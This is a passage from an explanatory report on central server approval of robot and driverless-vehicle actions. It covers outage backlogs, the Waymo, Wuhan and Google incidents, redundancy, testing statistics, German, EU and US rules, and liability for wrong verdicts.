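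The surge in requests can't explain everything, because the vehicle near the substation was blocking traffic more than two hours before the surge began. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts suspected the blackout had also cut mobile service between the vehicles and their agents. Waymo didn't mention mobile coverage in its explanation. Bystanders can't tell whether a stopped vehicle is waiting for a busy agent or has no signal.

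Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer vehicles and is now adapting them to its current scale. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there ask less often. It also told the city it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. According to CPUC (2026), the regulator's staff later asked for more information about protecting riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May 2026.

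Marking an area as blacked out resembles an advance approval, because one decision replaces many separate requests. This reduces the load when it is highest. However, fewer of the vehicle's decisions at dark junctions are checked, so the company needs evidence that the vehicle can handle those junctions alone.

### How a backlog outlasts its cause

Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog may partly explain this, since a queue can last much longer than the surge that created it.

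If the hypothetical approval server passes 1% of its requests to people, they receive 20,000 a day, or 0.23 a second. Eight agents who take 20 seconds per request can answer 0.4 a second, so they are busy 58% of the time and seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

Now a minor earthquake shakes a city that is home to 30% of the robots. Within ten minutes, each of those 3,000 robots asks a person to check the room before it moves again. The usual requests add another 139, and the agents answer 240:

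backlog = 3,000 + 139 − 240 ≈ 2,900 requests

Once the surge is over, the agents can reduce the backlog only with the capacity left over from ordinary work:

time to clear = backlog ÷ (answering rate − normal arrival rate) = 2,899 ÷ (0.4 − 0.2315) ≈ 17,200 seconds

A ten-minute surge creates a backlog that takes nearly five hours to clear. If the agents answer requests in order of arrival, a robot that sends a request at the end of the surge waits two hours.

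If each request has a deadline of 45 seconds, much of that work would be useless, because the agents would spend the afternoon answering requests that had already expired while new ones expired in the queue. The server should discard a request as soon as it is too late to answer. The agents could then answer about 250 requests in time, and the queue would disappear within a minute of the surge ending. The other 2,900 or so robots would use their fallbacks, as nearly all of them would have had to anyway.

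Engineers call this load shedding. It works better if the server immediately tells the robots it is too busy, so they don't waste time waiting. The robots also have to avoid recreating the surge. If 3,000 of them asked again every minute, they would send 50 requests a second to agents who can answer only 0.4 a second. If each robot instead waited one minute and then doubled its wait after every attempt, it would ask again five times in the first hour instead of 60. Each wait also needs a random extra delay, as when robots reconnect after an outage.

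The server can also answer the most urgent requests first. If 5% of the requests in the surge concern medicine or a resident who needs lifting, that is about 157 requests in ten minutes, fewer than the 240 the agents can answer. The server should set priority by the type of behaviour, because a robot's model might label everything urgent. Calls from ambulance crews and firefighters need their own staff so these calls never wait behind routine questions.

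Hiring enough people for the worst ten minutes is rarely practical:

agents needed = requests per second × seconds per request = 5.23 × 20 ≈ 105

Even a few extra people would clear the backlog much faster, though. Adding eight agents half an hour after the earthquake would double the staff and more than triple the capacity left over from ordinary work. The original backlog would then clear about an hour and 40 minutes after the surge ended, instead of nearly five hours.

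The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to handle identical requests from thousands of robots together. An agent could check a sample of homes and then give every robot in the city a brief advance approval to move slowly. A mistake by the agent would affect 3,000 homes, so this method suits cautious permissions better than broad ones.

### The halt in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles had stopped. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other cars had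 hit some of the stopped taxis.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road, so that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the vehicle gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic passing nearby. According to the Chinese news site iFeng Tech, another passenger said the emergency button repeatedly disconnected him and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

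Police attributed the halt to a suspected system failure, which doesn't specify what failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the vehicles and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Some Chinese reports state the communication breakdown as fact, but it isn't an official finding. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish its conclusions, and by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese news site. In his prepared remarks to investors in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned only "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

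The Wuhan halt shows that many vehicles in one fleet can stop within a short time, and that the channels for getting help can fail when everyone needs them. It is not evidence that an approval server failed. Zhu said the vehicles should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic.

The outage also affected rival operators Pony AI and WeRide, which said their services were running normally. China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, which kept every operator from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. China gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August, people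 could again hail Apollo Go vehicles in three Wuhan districts.

China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles in August, which takes effect the following July, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A draft completed in June required vehicles to handle the situation with their own systems if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, according to an iFeng Tech commentary.

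### When a new policy crashed Google's checks

A better-documented failure occurred on 12 June 2025, when Google's Service Control software crashed around the world. Service Control does a job similar to an approval server's, checking requests to Google's cloud services against policies and usage quotas. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on the crash.

Google had added new checking code to Service Control and released it one region at a time. This is normally a good way to catch mistakes, but the faulty part ran only when processing a certain kind of policy, and none arrived during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change added an entry with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, the new code tried to read the missing data, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

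The code had no proper handling for such an error. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually. Google's report, as reproduced by Ventrata, said a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. The restarting programs then made recovery harder because they all contacted the database at once, without random delays, and overloaded it, according to BestHub's summary of the report. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives the outage's duration as seven hours and 27 minutes, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI and Shopify among the affected companies.

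Google had separate servers in each region, but they all read the same policy. BTW Media argues that the larger fault was that no region could reject the policy before the others received it. That seems right, because blank fields are a common mistake and a design that lets one of them stop every region will eventually fail.

The robot company could make the same mistake with the kettle rule. A blank fill limit might crash the server and leave the robots with no verdicts at all, whereas a wrong limit produces wrong verdicts. Urgent bans are the riskiest because the company wants to apply them everywhere at once. Testing each ban on one server for a minute before copying it to the others would allow only about seven more kettle trips under the old rule, which is worth accepting to avoid a fleet-wide crash.

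Each server should also keep the last set of rules that loaded correctly and return to it if a new set fails. It has to alert staff when it does, or they may believe a new ban is in force when no robot is following it.

### What each protection leaves exposed

The usual protections each deal with some failures and leave others that can still reach the whole fleet.

| Protection | What it limits | Shared fault that remains |
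|---|---|---|
| Copies of the server | Broken hardware or a failed data centre | The same software, rules and keys in every copy |
| Separate groups of robots | The number of robots that one fault can stop | Anything the company sends to every group at once |
| Load shedding | Long backlogs | An event that makes most requests urgent |
| Spare staff | Surges of questions for people | An event that also cuts off the staff |
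| Approval by two separate servers | A stolen key or a server under an attacker's control | A weakness that both servers have |

A second server helps much less if some faults take down both. If two servers each work 99.95% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for only about eight seconds a year. But if one failure in ten affects both, they will be down together for about 26 minutes a year. Nearly all of that time comes from shared faults, so adding a third server would save only about six seconds, and the company would gain more by finding out what those faults are.

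The remaining servers must also be able to carry the load when one fails. If two servers each run at 60% of capacity and one stops, the other has to handle 120% and may fail too. Each of the two should therefore stay below 50%, while servers in a group of ten can each run at up to 90%, which leaves much less capacity unused.

Splitting the fleet into separate groups limits how many robots one failure can stop, but does not make failures less frequent. The company could divide the fleet into ten groups of 1,000 robots, each with its own server and its own copy of the rules. If each server is still down for 4.4 hours a year, at different times, some group will be offline for about 44 hours a year. Staff would deal with more incidents, but each would stop 1,000 robots instead of 10,000.

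The company must then decide whether each group covers one city or is spread across many. With one group per city, a local emergency can overload only that city's server. With spread groups, ten servers share the surge, and one server's failure affects only a tenth of the robots in each city. But an unusual request that crashes the judging software would reach all ten servers. Spreading the groups therefore seems better suited to a company that has tested its software thoroughly.

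Spare staff need a different building, power supply and network from the regular team, because one event can increase the demand for help while making it harder to provide. Waymo's facilities lost power in the same blackout that later caused the surge in requests.

### If an attacker controls the server

A broken server leaves robots without verdicts, but an attacker who controls it can approve anything for every robot. The enforcement points would accept these approvals because the signatures would be genuine. The attacker could also refuse every request, which would have much the same effect as an outage.

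The fixed limits on each device are the first defence. For instance, no server verdict should be able to raise the arm's top speed near people. Limits on how often the robot can do something help less, because a burglar needs it to unlock the door only once.

For the most dangerous behaviours, the robot could require approvals from two servers with different keys and different administrators. If each server works 99.95% of the time, the robot will be unable to get both approvals for about 8.8 hours a year, compared with 4.4 hours with one server. Accepting approvals from any two of three servers would reduce this to about 24 seconds a year if the servers fail independently. But three servers would then receive the household's data, and if they all ran the same software, an attacker could use one weakness to take over all three.

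The company must also be able to replace a stolen key. It could keep a second private key offline and use it only to approve the server's keys, each of which might be valid for a week. A thief who copied the server's key could use it for a week at most, even against a robot that never received the warning. But if the company forgot to renew the key, every robot would reject every verdict at the same moment. As with advance approvals, renewing the key well before it expires leaves time to fix a failed renewal.

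### If the provider closes

Running more copies of a server can't keep devices working if the company shuts them all down for good. In May 2016, Nest, which had bought Revolv, closed the service for Revolv's home-automation hubs, and the hubs stopped working.

If the robot company went bankrupt, its robots' advance approvals would expire, and the robots would then refuse everything that needed a verdict. A final update could remove the approval step, but 10,000 robots would then open doors and hand out medicine without a check that their designers considered necessary.

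A safer plan is to arrange for another operator to take over. The company can deposit the server software and rules with an independent trustee, along with a recovery key that lets the robots accept a new operator. The robots must recognise that key from the day they are sold, because a bankrupt company may not be able to update them. The new operator also needs staff who can update the rules as new products and hazards appear.

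The company can set money aside for this. If the automated server cost $2 per robot per month, running it for another year would cost $240,000, or $24 per robot. Keeping eight agents on duty around the clock for a year would take about 70,000 hours and, at $25 an hour, cost about $1.75 million, or $175 per robot. These prices are invented, but they suggest that the automated checks would be easier to keep running after the company closes than the human ones. Each household should therefore name a carer who could take over approving behaviours that need a person's approval, such as lifting a resident.

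## Testing the system and assigning responsibility

Before the robot company relies on its server, it has to show that the server rarely approves anything dangerous and that the robots stay safe when the server fails. It should set the pass marks before testing starts, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

The company can test in three stages. It first sends recorded and staged requests to the server, with no robot involved. It then deliberately breaks the connection in a test house, using dummies instead of people. Finally, it runs a small pilot in real homes, where a trained person watches every behaviour that needs the server's approval.

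### Six measures

The pass marks below are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | Unsafe proposals approved ÷ all unsafe proposals | Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Wrong refusals | Safe proposals refused ÷ all safe proposals | Below 2% |
| Missed deadlines | Requests with no checked verdict in time ÷ all requests | Below 0.07% in every home |
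| Fallbacks | Number per robot per week, and how each one ended | One a week or fewer, all ending safely |
| Behaviours without a valid verdict | Compulsory behaviours that match no verdict | None, apart from planned fallbacks |
| Data sent per request | Size, contents and destination | Under 1 kilobyte unless the behaviour needs a picture, with only the listed fields, sent only to the company |

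Measuring wrong approvals as a share of all proposals can make a useless server look acceptable. If one proposal in 2,000 is unsafe, a server that approves everything would wrongly approve only 0.05% of all proposals and would pass a 0.1% limit. Its wrong-approval rate among unsafe proposals would be 100%.

Two reviewers should label each case as safe or unsafe before they see the server's verdict. They need more information than the server had, such as a full video of the room. If they saw only the short request about the hot water, they would miss the hidden toddler, as the server did, and mark a wrong approval as correct. The company should also score the verdict separately from what the robot did next, because the robot's local check can block an action that the server wrongly approved.

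The robot's log isn't enough for the last two measures. If a command reaches the lock by another route, the enforcement point has no record of it, so the testers should fit a separate sensor to the bolt and match every movement to a verdict. They should measure outgoing data at the home's router, where they can also spot transfers to unexpected addresses.

### How many cases are enough

If the server wrongly approves a share p of unsafe proposals, and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the company needs enough cases that a server with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

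0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the limit, which gives 3,000 cases here and 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good servers. The company can allow an error or two if it uses more cases:

| Wrong approvals allowed | Unsafe cases needed | Chance that a server with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
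| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row in advance. If it planned for 2,995 cases but extended the test to 4,740 if it found one error, a server exactly at the limit would have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A limit of 0.1% may still be too loose. If the fleet answers the door to 20,000 visitors a day and 1% of them should be kept out, a server that just meets the limit lets in one of these people every five days. The limit is also hard to meet. The best judge in the OSGuard tests of computer-use agents let through about 10% of the actions it should have blocked, which would mean about 300 errors in 2,995 cases. Fixed rules for a narrow behaviour seem much more likely to pass than a language model judging anything a robot might propose.

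Repeated cases don't add to the size of a test because they give no new information. If the server always gives the same answer to the same request, sending that request 3,000 times tests one case. If the testers photograph 300 scenes and make ten slightly brighter or darker copies of each, and the server treats all copies of a scene alike, they still have only 300 cases. A perfect score on those cases shows only that the error rate is below about 1%.

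Similar cases count for something, but less than they seem to. A common estimate is:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases from each home, and r measures how similar the errors within one home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 cases from 30 homes and an r of 0.1, the effective number is 3,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 275. A perfect score would support a limit of about 1.1%, eleven times the limit the company wanted. It would be far better to test one case from each of 3,000 homes than 100 from each of 30.

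The same problem affects the timing tests. Ten robots would send 28,000 requests in two weeks, but over only ten Wi-Fi connections.

The test cases must also resemble the situations the robots will face. Staged burglars may behave differently from real ones, and real ones will change their methods once they learn what works. No number of test cases can solve this, so the company still needs protections that don't depend on the server's judgement, such as a changing visitor code.

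A test result applies only to the version tested, so a new judging model needs a new test. If engineers used some of the cases to improve the server, they need fresh ones for the final test. For an urgent rule change, the company can at least rerun the old cases. This may reveal that something has got worse, but it doesn't prove that the new error rate is below the limit.

### Breaking the system on purpose

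Most of the remaining tests check ordinary software, so the pass marks can be strict.

| Test | What the testers do | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | Disconnect the robot before a request, during the wait and halfway through a behaviour | Nothing that needs a verdict starts without one, and anything under way reaches its planned safe state |
| Delay the link | Deliver one verdict just before the deadline and one just after, then have the server accept a connection and never answer | The robot uses the first verdict, rejects the second and starts its fallback at the deadline |
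| Send old verdicts | Deliver a genuine approval after it expires, and replay one that the robot has already used | The robot rejects both, even after a restart |
| Send malformed verdicts | Leave fields blank, change a character, remove a condition, sign with the wrong key | The robot treats each verdict as missing, keeps running and accepts the next valid one |
| Change the scene | Swap the visitor while the robot waits | The door stays locked |
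| Go around the check | Try to open the lock through the maintenance port, the phone app and the mode for teaching the arm | The bolt doesn't move without a valid verdict |
| Simulate a regional surge | Have 3,000 simulated robots ask for a person within ten minutes | Urgent requests get answers in time, the server discards expired ones, and robots elsewhere get automated verdicts as fast as usual |

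The robot fails the test if it accepts even one expired or altered verdict, because that is a programming error, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

In the surge test, the queue should be empty about a minute after the surge ends. That figure is based on agents needing 20 seconds per request. Tired or confused people may need longer, so real agents should take part in at least one drill. The testers should then repeat the surge with one server switched off.

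German rules for driverless vehicles are a useful model for such tests. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which regulates the approval and operation of these vehicles, allows testers to cause faults artificially and put a vehicle in surroundings it wasn't designed for. The manufacturer must identify dangerous scenarios, and testers must try each one with at least three combinations of conditions. They may use simulation if its results don't differ significantly from those of a representative set of real trials, but the vehicle must also pass tests in real traffic.

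For the robot that lifts people, three combinations could be cutting the link just after the dummy leaves the bed, at the highest point of the lift, and just before the robot sets the dummy down.

### Technical supervision in Germany

Germany also has the closest legal equivalent to server approval. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the road traffic act, requires a person called the technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle. Parliament last amended both the act and the regulation through a law of 12 May 2026. In the current text, the main procedure has four steps:

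1. The vehicle finds that it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. It enters a minimal risk condition, with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and must release the manoeuvre if the data is good enough to judge it and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
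4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, unless its own check finds that this would endanger someone.

If the vehicle can't continue for some other reason, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle still does the driving and must not carry out a dangerous one. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must be able to switch off its autonomous driving at any time and must contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

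This is much closer to server approval than Waymo's usual arrangement is, because the vehicle stops and waits for an answer. But like Waymo's cars in the closed freeway lanes, the vehicle can't request help with a problem it doesn't recognise.

The act also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the supervisor breaks or if someone gains unauthorised access to it. This applies even when the vehicle needs no decision from the supervisor. In the terms used for the robots, the whole vehicle fails closed, although it can still drive itself to a safe place.

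That is sensible for one vehicle but could cause long delays across a fleet. A vehicle without ordinary driving controls can leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor prompts it, and the supervisor must first investigate why it stopped and record the result. If a mobile network fault stopped 300 such vehicles in one city, and five supervisors each needed three minutes per vehicle, the last vehicle would move three hours after the network recovered. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the regulation requires that it be removed immediately and lets the supervisor investigate afterwards, but someone must still reach the vehicle to remove it.

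Under the regulation, the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must prove that the supervisor can release manoeuvres and switch off autonomous driving at all times in the approved area. If that is no longer certain, the authority must revoke the area's approval. Neither text sets a maximum delay for the link. Both require a "sufficiently" stable and secure connection, which leaves the manufacturer and the authority to set the limit.

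The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Assistants can do the work if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

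There is little experience of how well all this works. The Bundestag's research service describes Germany as a pioneer in legislating for automated driving, but Kellerhoff (2026) reports in *9 Jahre Testmodus* that the country has been testing self-driving buses for nine years and that two former showcase projects have closed. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants larger model regions to speed up the move to regular service. Germany's experience therefore doesn't yet show how supervisors cope with a large fleet, although its rules show how a legislator can define approval.

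### What EU law requires of the robot and its server

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can make the approval server legally part of the robot. The Act covers remote data processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. The invented robot can't open the door to a visitor without a verdict from its server, so the server would qualify. The company would have to assess the security of the server and the robot together and fix vulnerabilities in both, normally for at least five years.

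| EU law | What it would mean for server approval | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protect the robot and server from attack, keep essential functions available after an incident, and process only necessary data | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Ensure that a remote connection, or the loss of wireless control, doesn't create a hazard | From 20 January 2027 |
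| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered through product-safety laws |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Have a legal basis for using personal data, collect no more than necessary, secure it, and assess high-risk uses beforehand | Since 25 May 2018 |

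The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own security rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A factory robot is clearly machinery, but a household robot that vacuums, hands out medicine and lifts people could be an appliance, a machine or a medical device, depending on the purpose the company sells it for. The company needs to settle the classification early, because it also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

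The GDPR is the law most certain to apply, since requests about visitors and medicine contain personal data, and health data has extra protection. Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles already makes data protection part of vehicle approval. Manufacturers must include a data protection impact assessment in their security plans, and the data protection authority checks their compliance.

These laws don't require a device to get a server's approval before acting. A company that adds server approval takes on duties for the server and the data it receives, so central checking may not make compliance easier.

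### Remote assistance in the United States

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards governing remote assistance for driverless vehicles. All seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Without the number of requests, nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could be one of ten thousand answers or one of ten million, and regulators would reasonably respond very differently in each case. Without revealing how their software works, the companies could publish the number of requests, the share that staff answered and the share of answers they later found to be wrong.

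Standards for staff also differ. About half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence, not a US one. Markey's office found no similar policy at the other six companies. Motional has a few staff without a licence, but only because a disability prevents them from getting one. The German practical test with simulated breakdowns seems a better safeguard than a US licence, which wouldn't prove that someone can judge a poor video image. Agents still need to know local rules to judge whether traffic has to stop for a school bus.

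The senator's office wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. It suggests stricter benchmarks for vehicles with no safety driver, since nobody on board can correct a mistake. It also points out that a vehicle that loses its connection can stop safely only if it can reach a safe place without guidance.

Even without a specific standard, the federal road-safety regulator can investigate the companies and seek recalls, as it has with Waymo, and states can make their own rules. Most of California's Senate Bill 1246 takes effect in July 2028, but its rules for remote drivers may not cover agents who only answer questions.

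### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Four parties can contribute to a wrong verdict or to the harm that follows. The table describes a sensible division of responsibility, but a court may divide it differently.

| Party | What it should answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The sensors, the enforcement point, the local check and the fallback | The robot reports one visitor when there are two, or accepts an expired approval |
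| Server operator | The judging model, the keys, the staffing and the version of the rules in use | The server applies last week's rules because an update failed |
| Rule writer | The content of the rule and the cases used to test it | The rule allows too much water in the kettle |
| Remote agent | A careless decision made with enough time and information | The agent approves a visitor without looking at the booking |

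An agent shouldn't automatically be blamed for a wrong answer. If the picture was blurred, or the operator allowed five seconds for a decision that needs twenty, the operator created the problem. German law lets the supervisor release a manoeuvre only when the vehicle's data is good enough to judge it. An approval system should likewise let an agent answer "not enough information", treat that answer as a refusal, and never penalise the agent for giving it.

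Responsibility often overlaps. Suppose someone mistypes the kettle's fill limit, the operator sends the rule to every robot without a trial, and the robot has no fixed limit of its own. The resident is scalded because all three protections failed. Blaming only the person who mistyped the limit would leave the other two weaknesses in place.

The resident shouldn't have to work out which company caused the accident before receiving compensation. It is fairer for the company that sold the robot to pay first and then recover money from its suppliers under their contracts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves in this direction for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and can make the manufacturer liable for a connected digital service, such as an approval server, if the manufacturer controls the service and the product can't perform a function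 without it.

Germany's road traffic act divides the duties for driverless vehicles among the manufacturer, the supervisor and the keeper. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle's electronics and radio link are secure and declare that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The supervisor must assess proposed manoeuvres and respond to warnings. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties, so hiring a supervisor doesn't relieve the keeper of responsibility for supervision.

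Assigning responsibility after an accident also depends on records. The act requires the keeper to store the times of released manoeuvres, the software version, commands sent from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. The keeper must do this when the supervisor intervenes, for example, or after an accident or near miss. People with a legal claim over an accident can demand the data they need from the keeper. In Austin, such records could show whether a slow connection misled the agent, as the senator asked.

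The robot company already has part of such a record if it keeps the digest, verdict and rule version after deleting a request. It should add the model version, the times measured by the robot, and a sensor reading that shows what the robot did. If an agent took part, the company would also need a record of what appeared on the agent's screen. When someone reports an injury, the company should also stop the robot from deleting its encrypted copy of the request, so that the evidence isn't lost before anyone asks for it.
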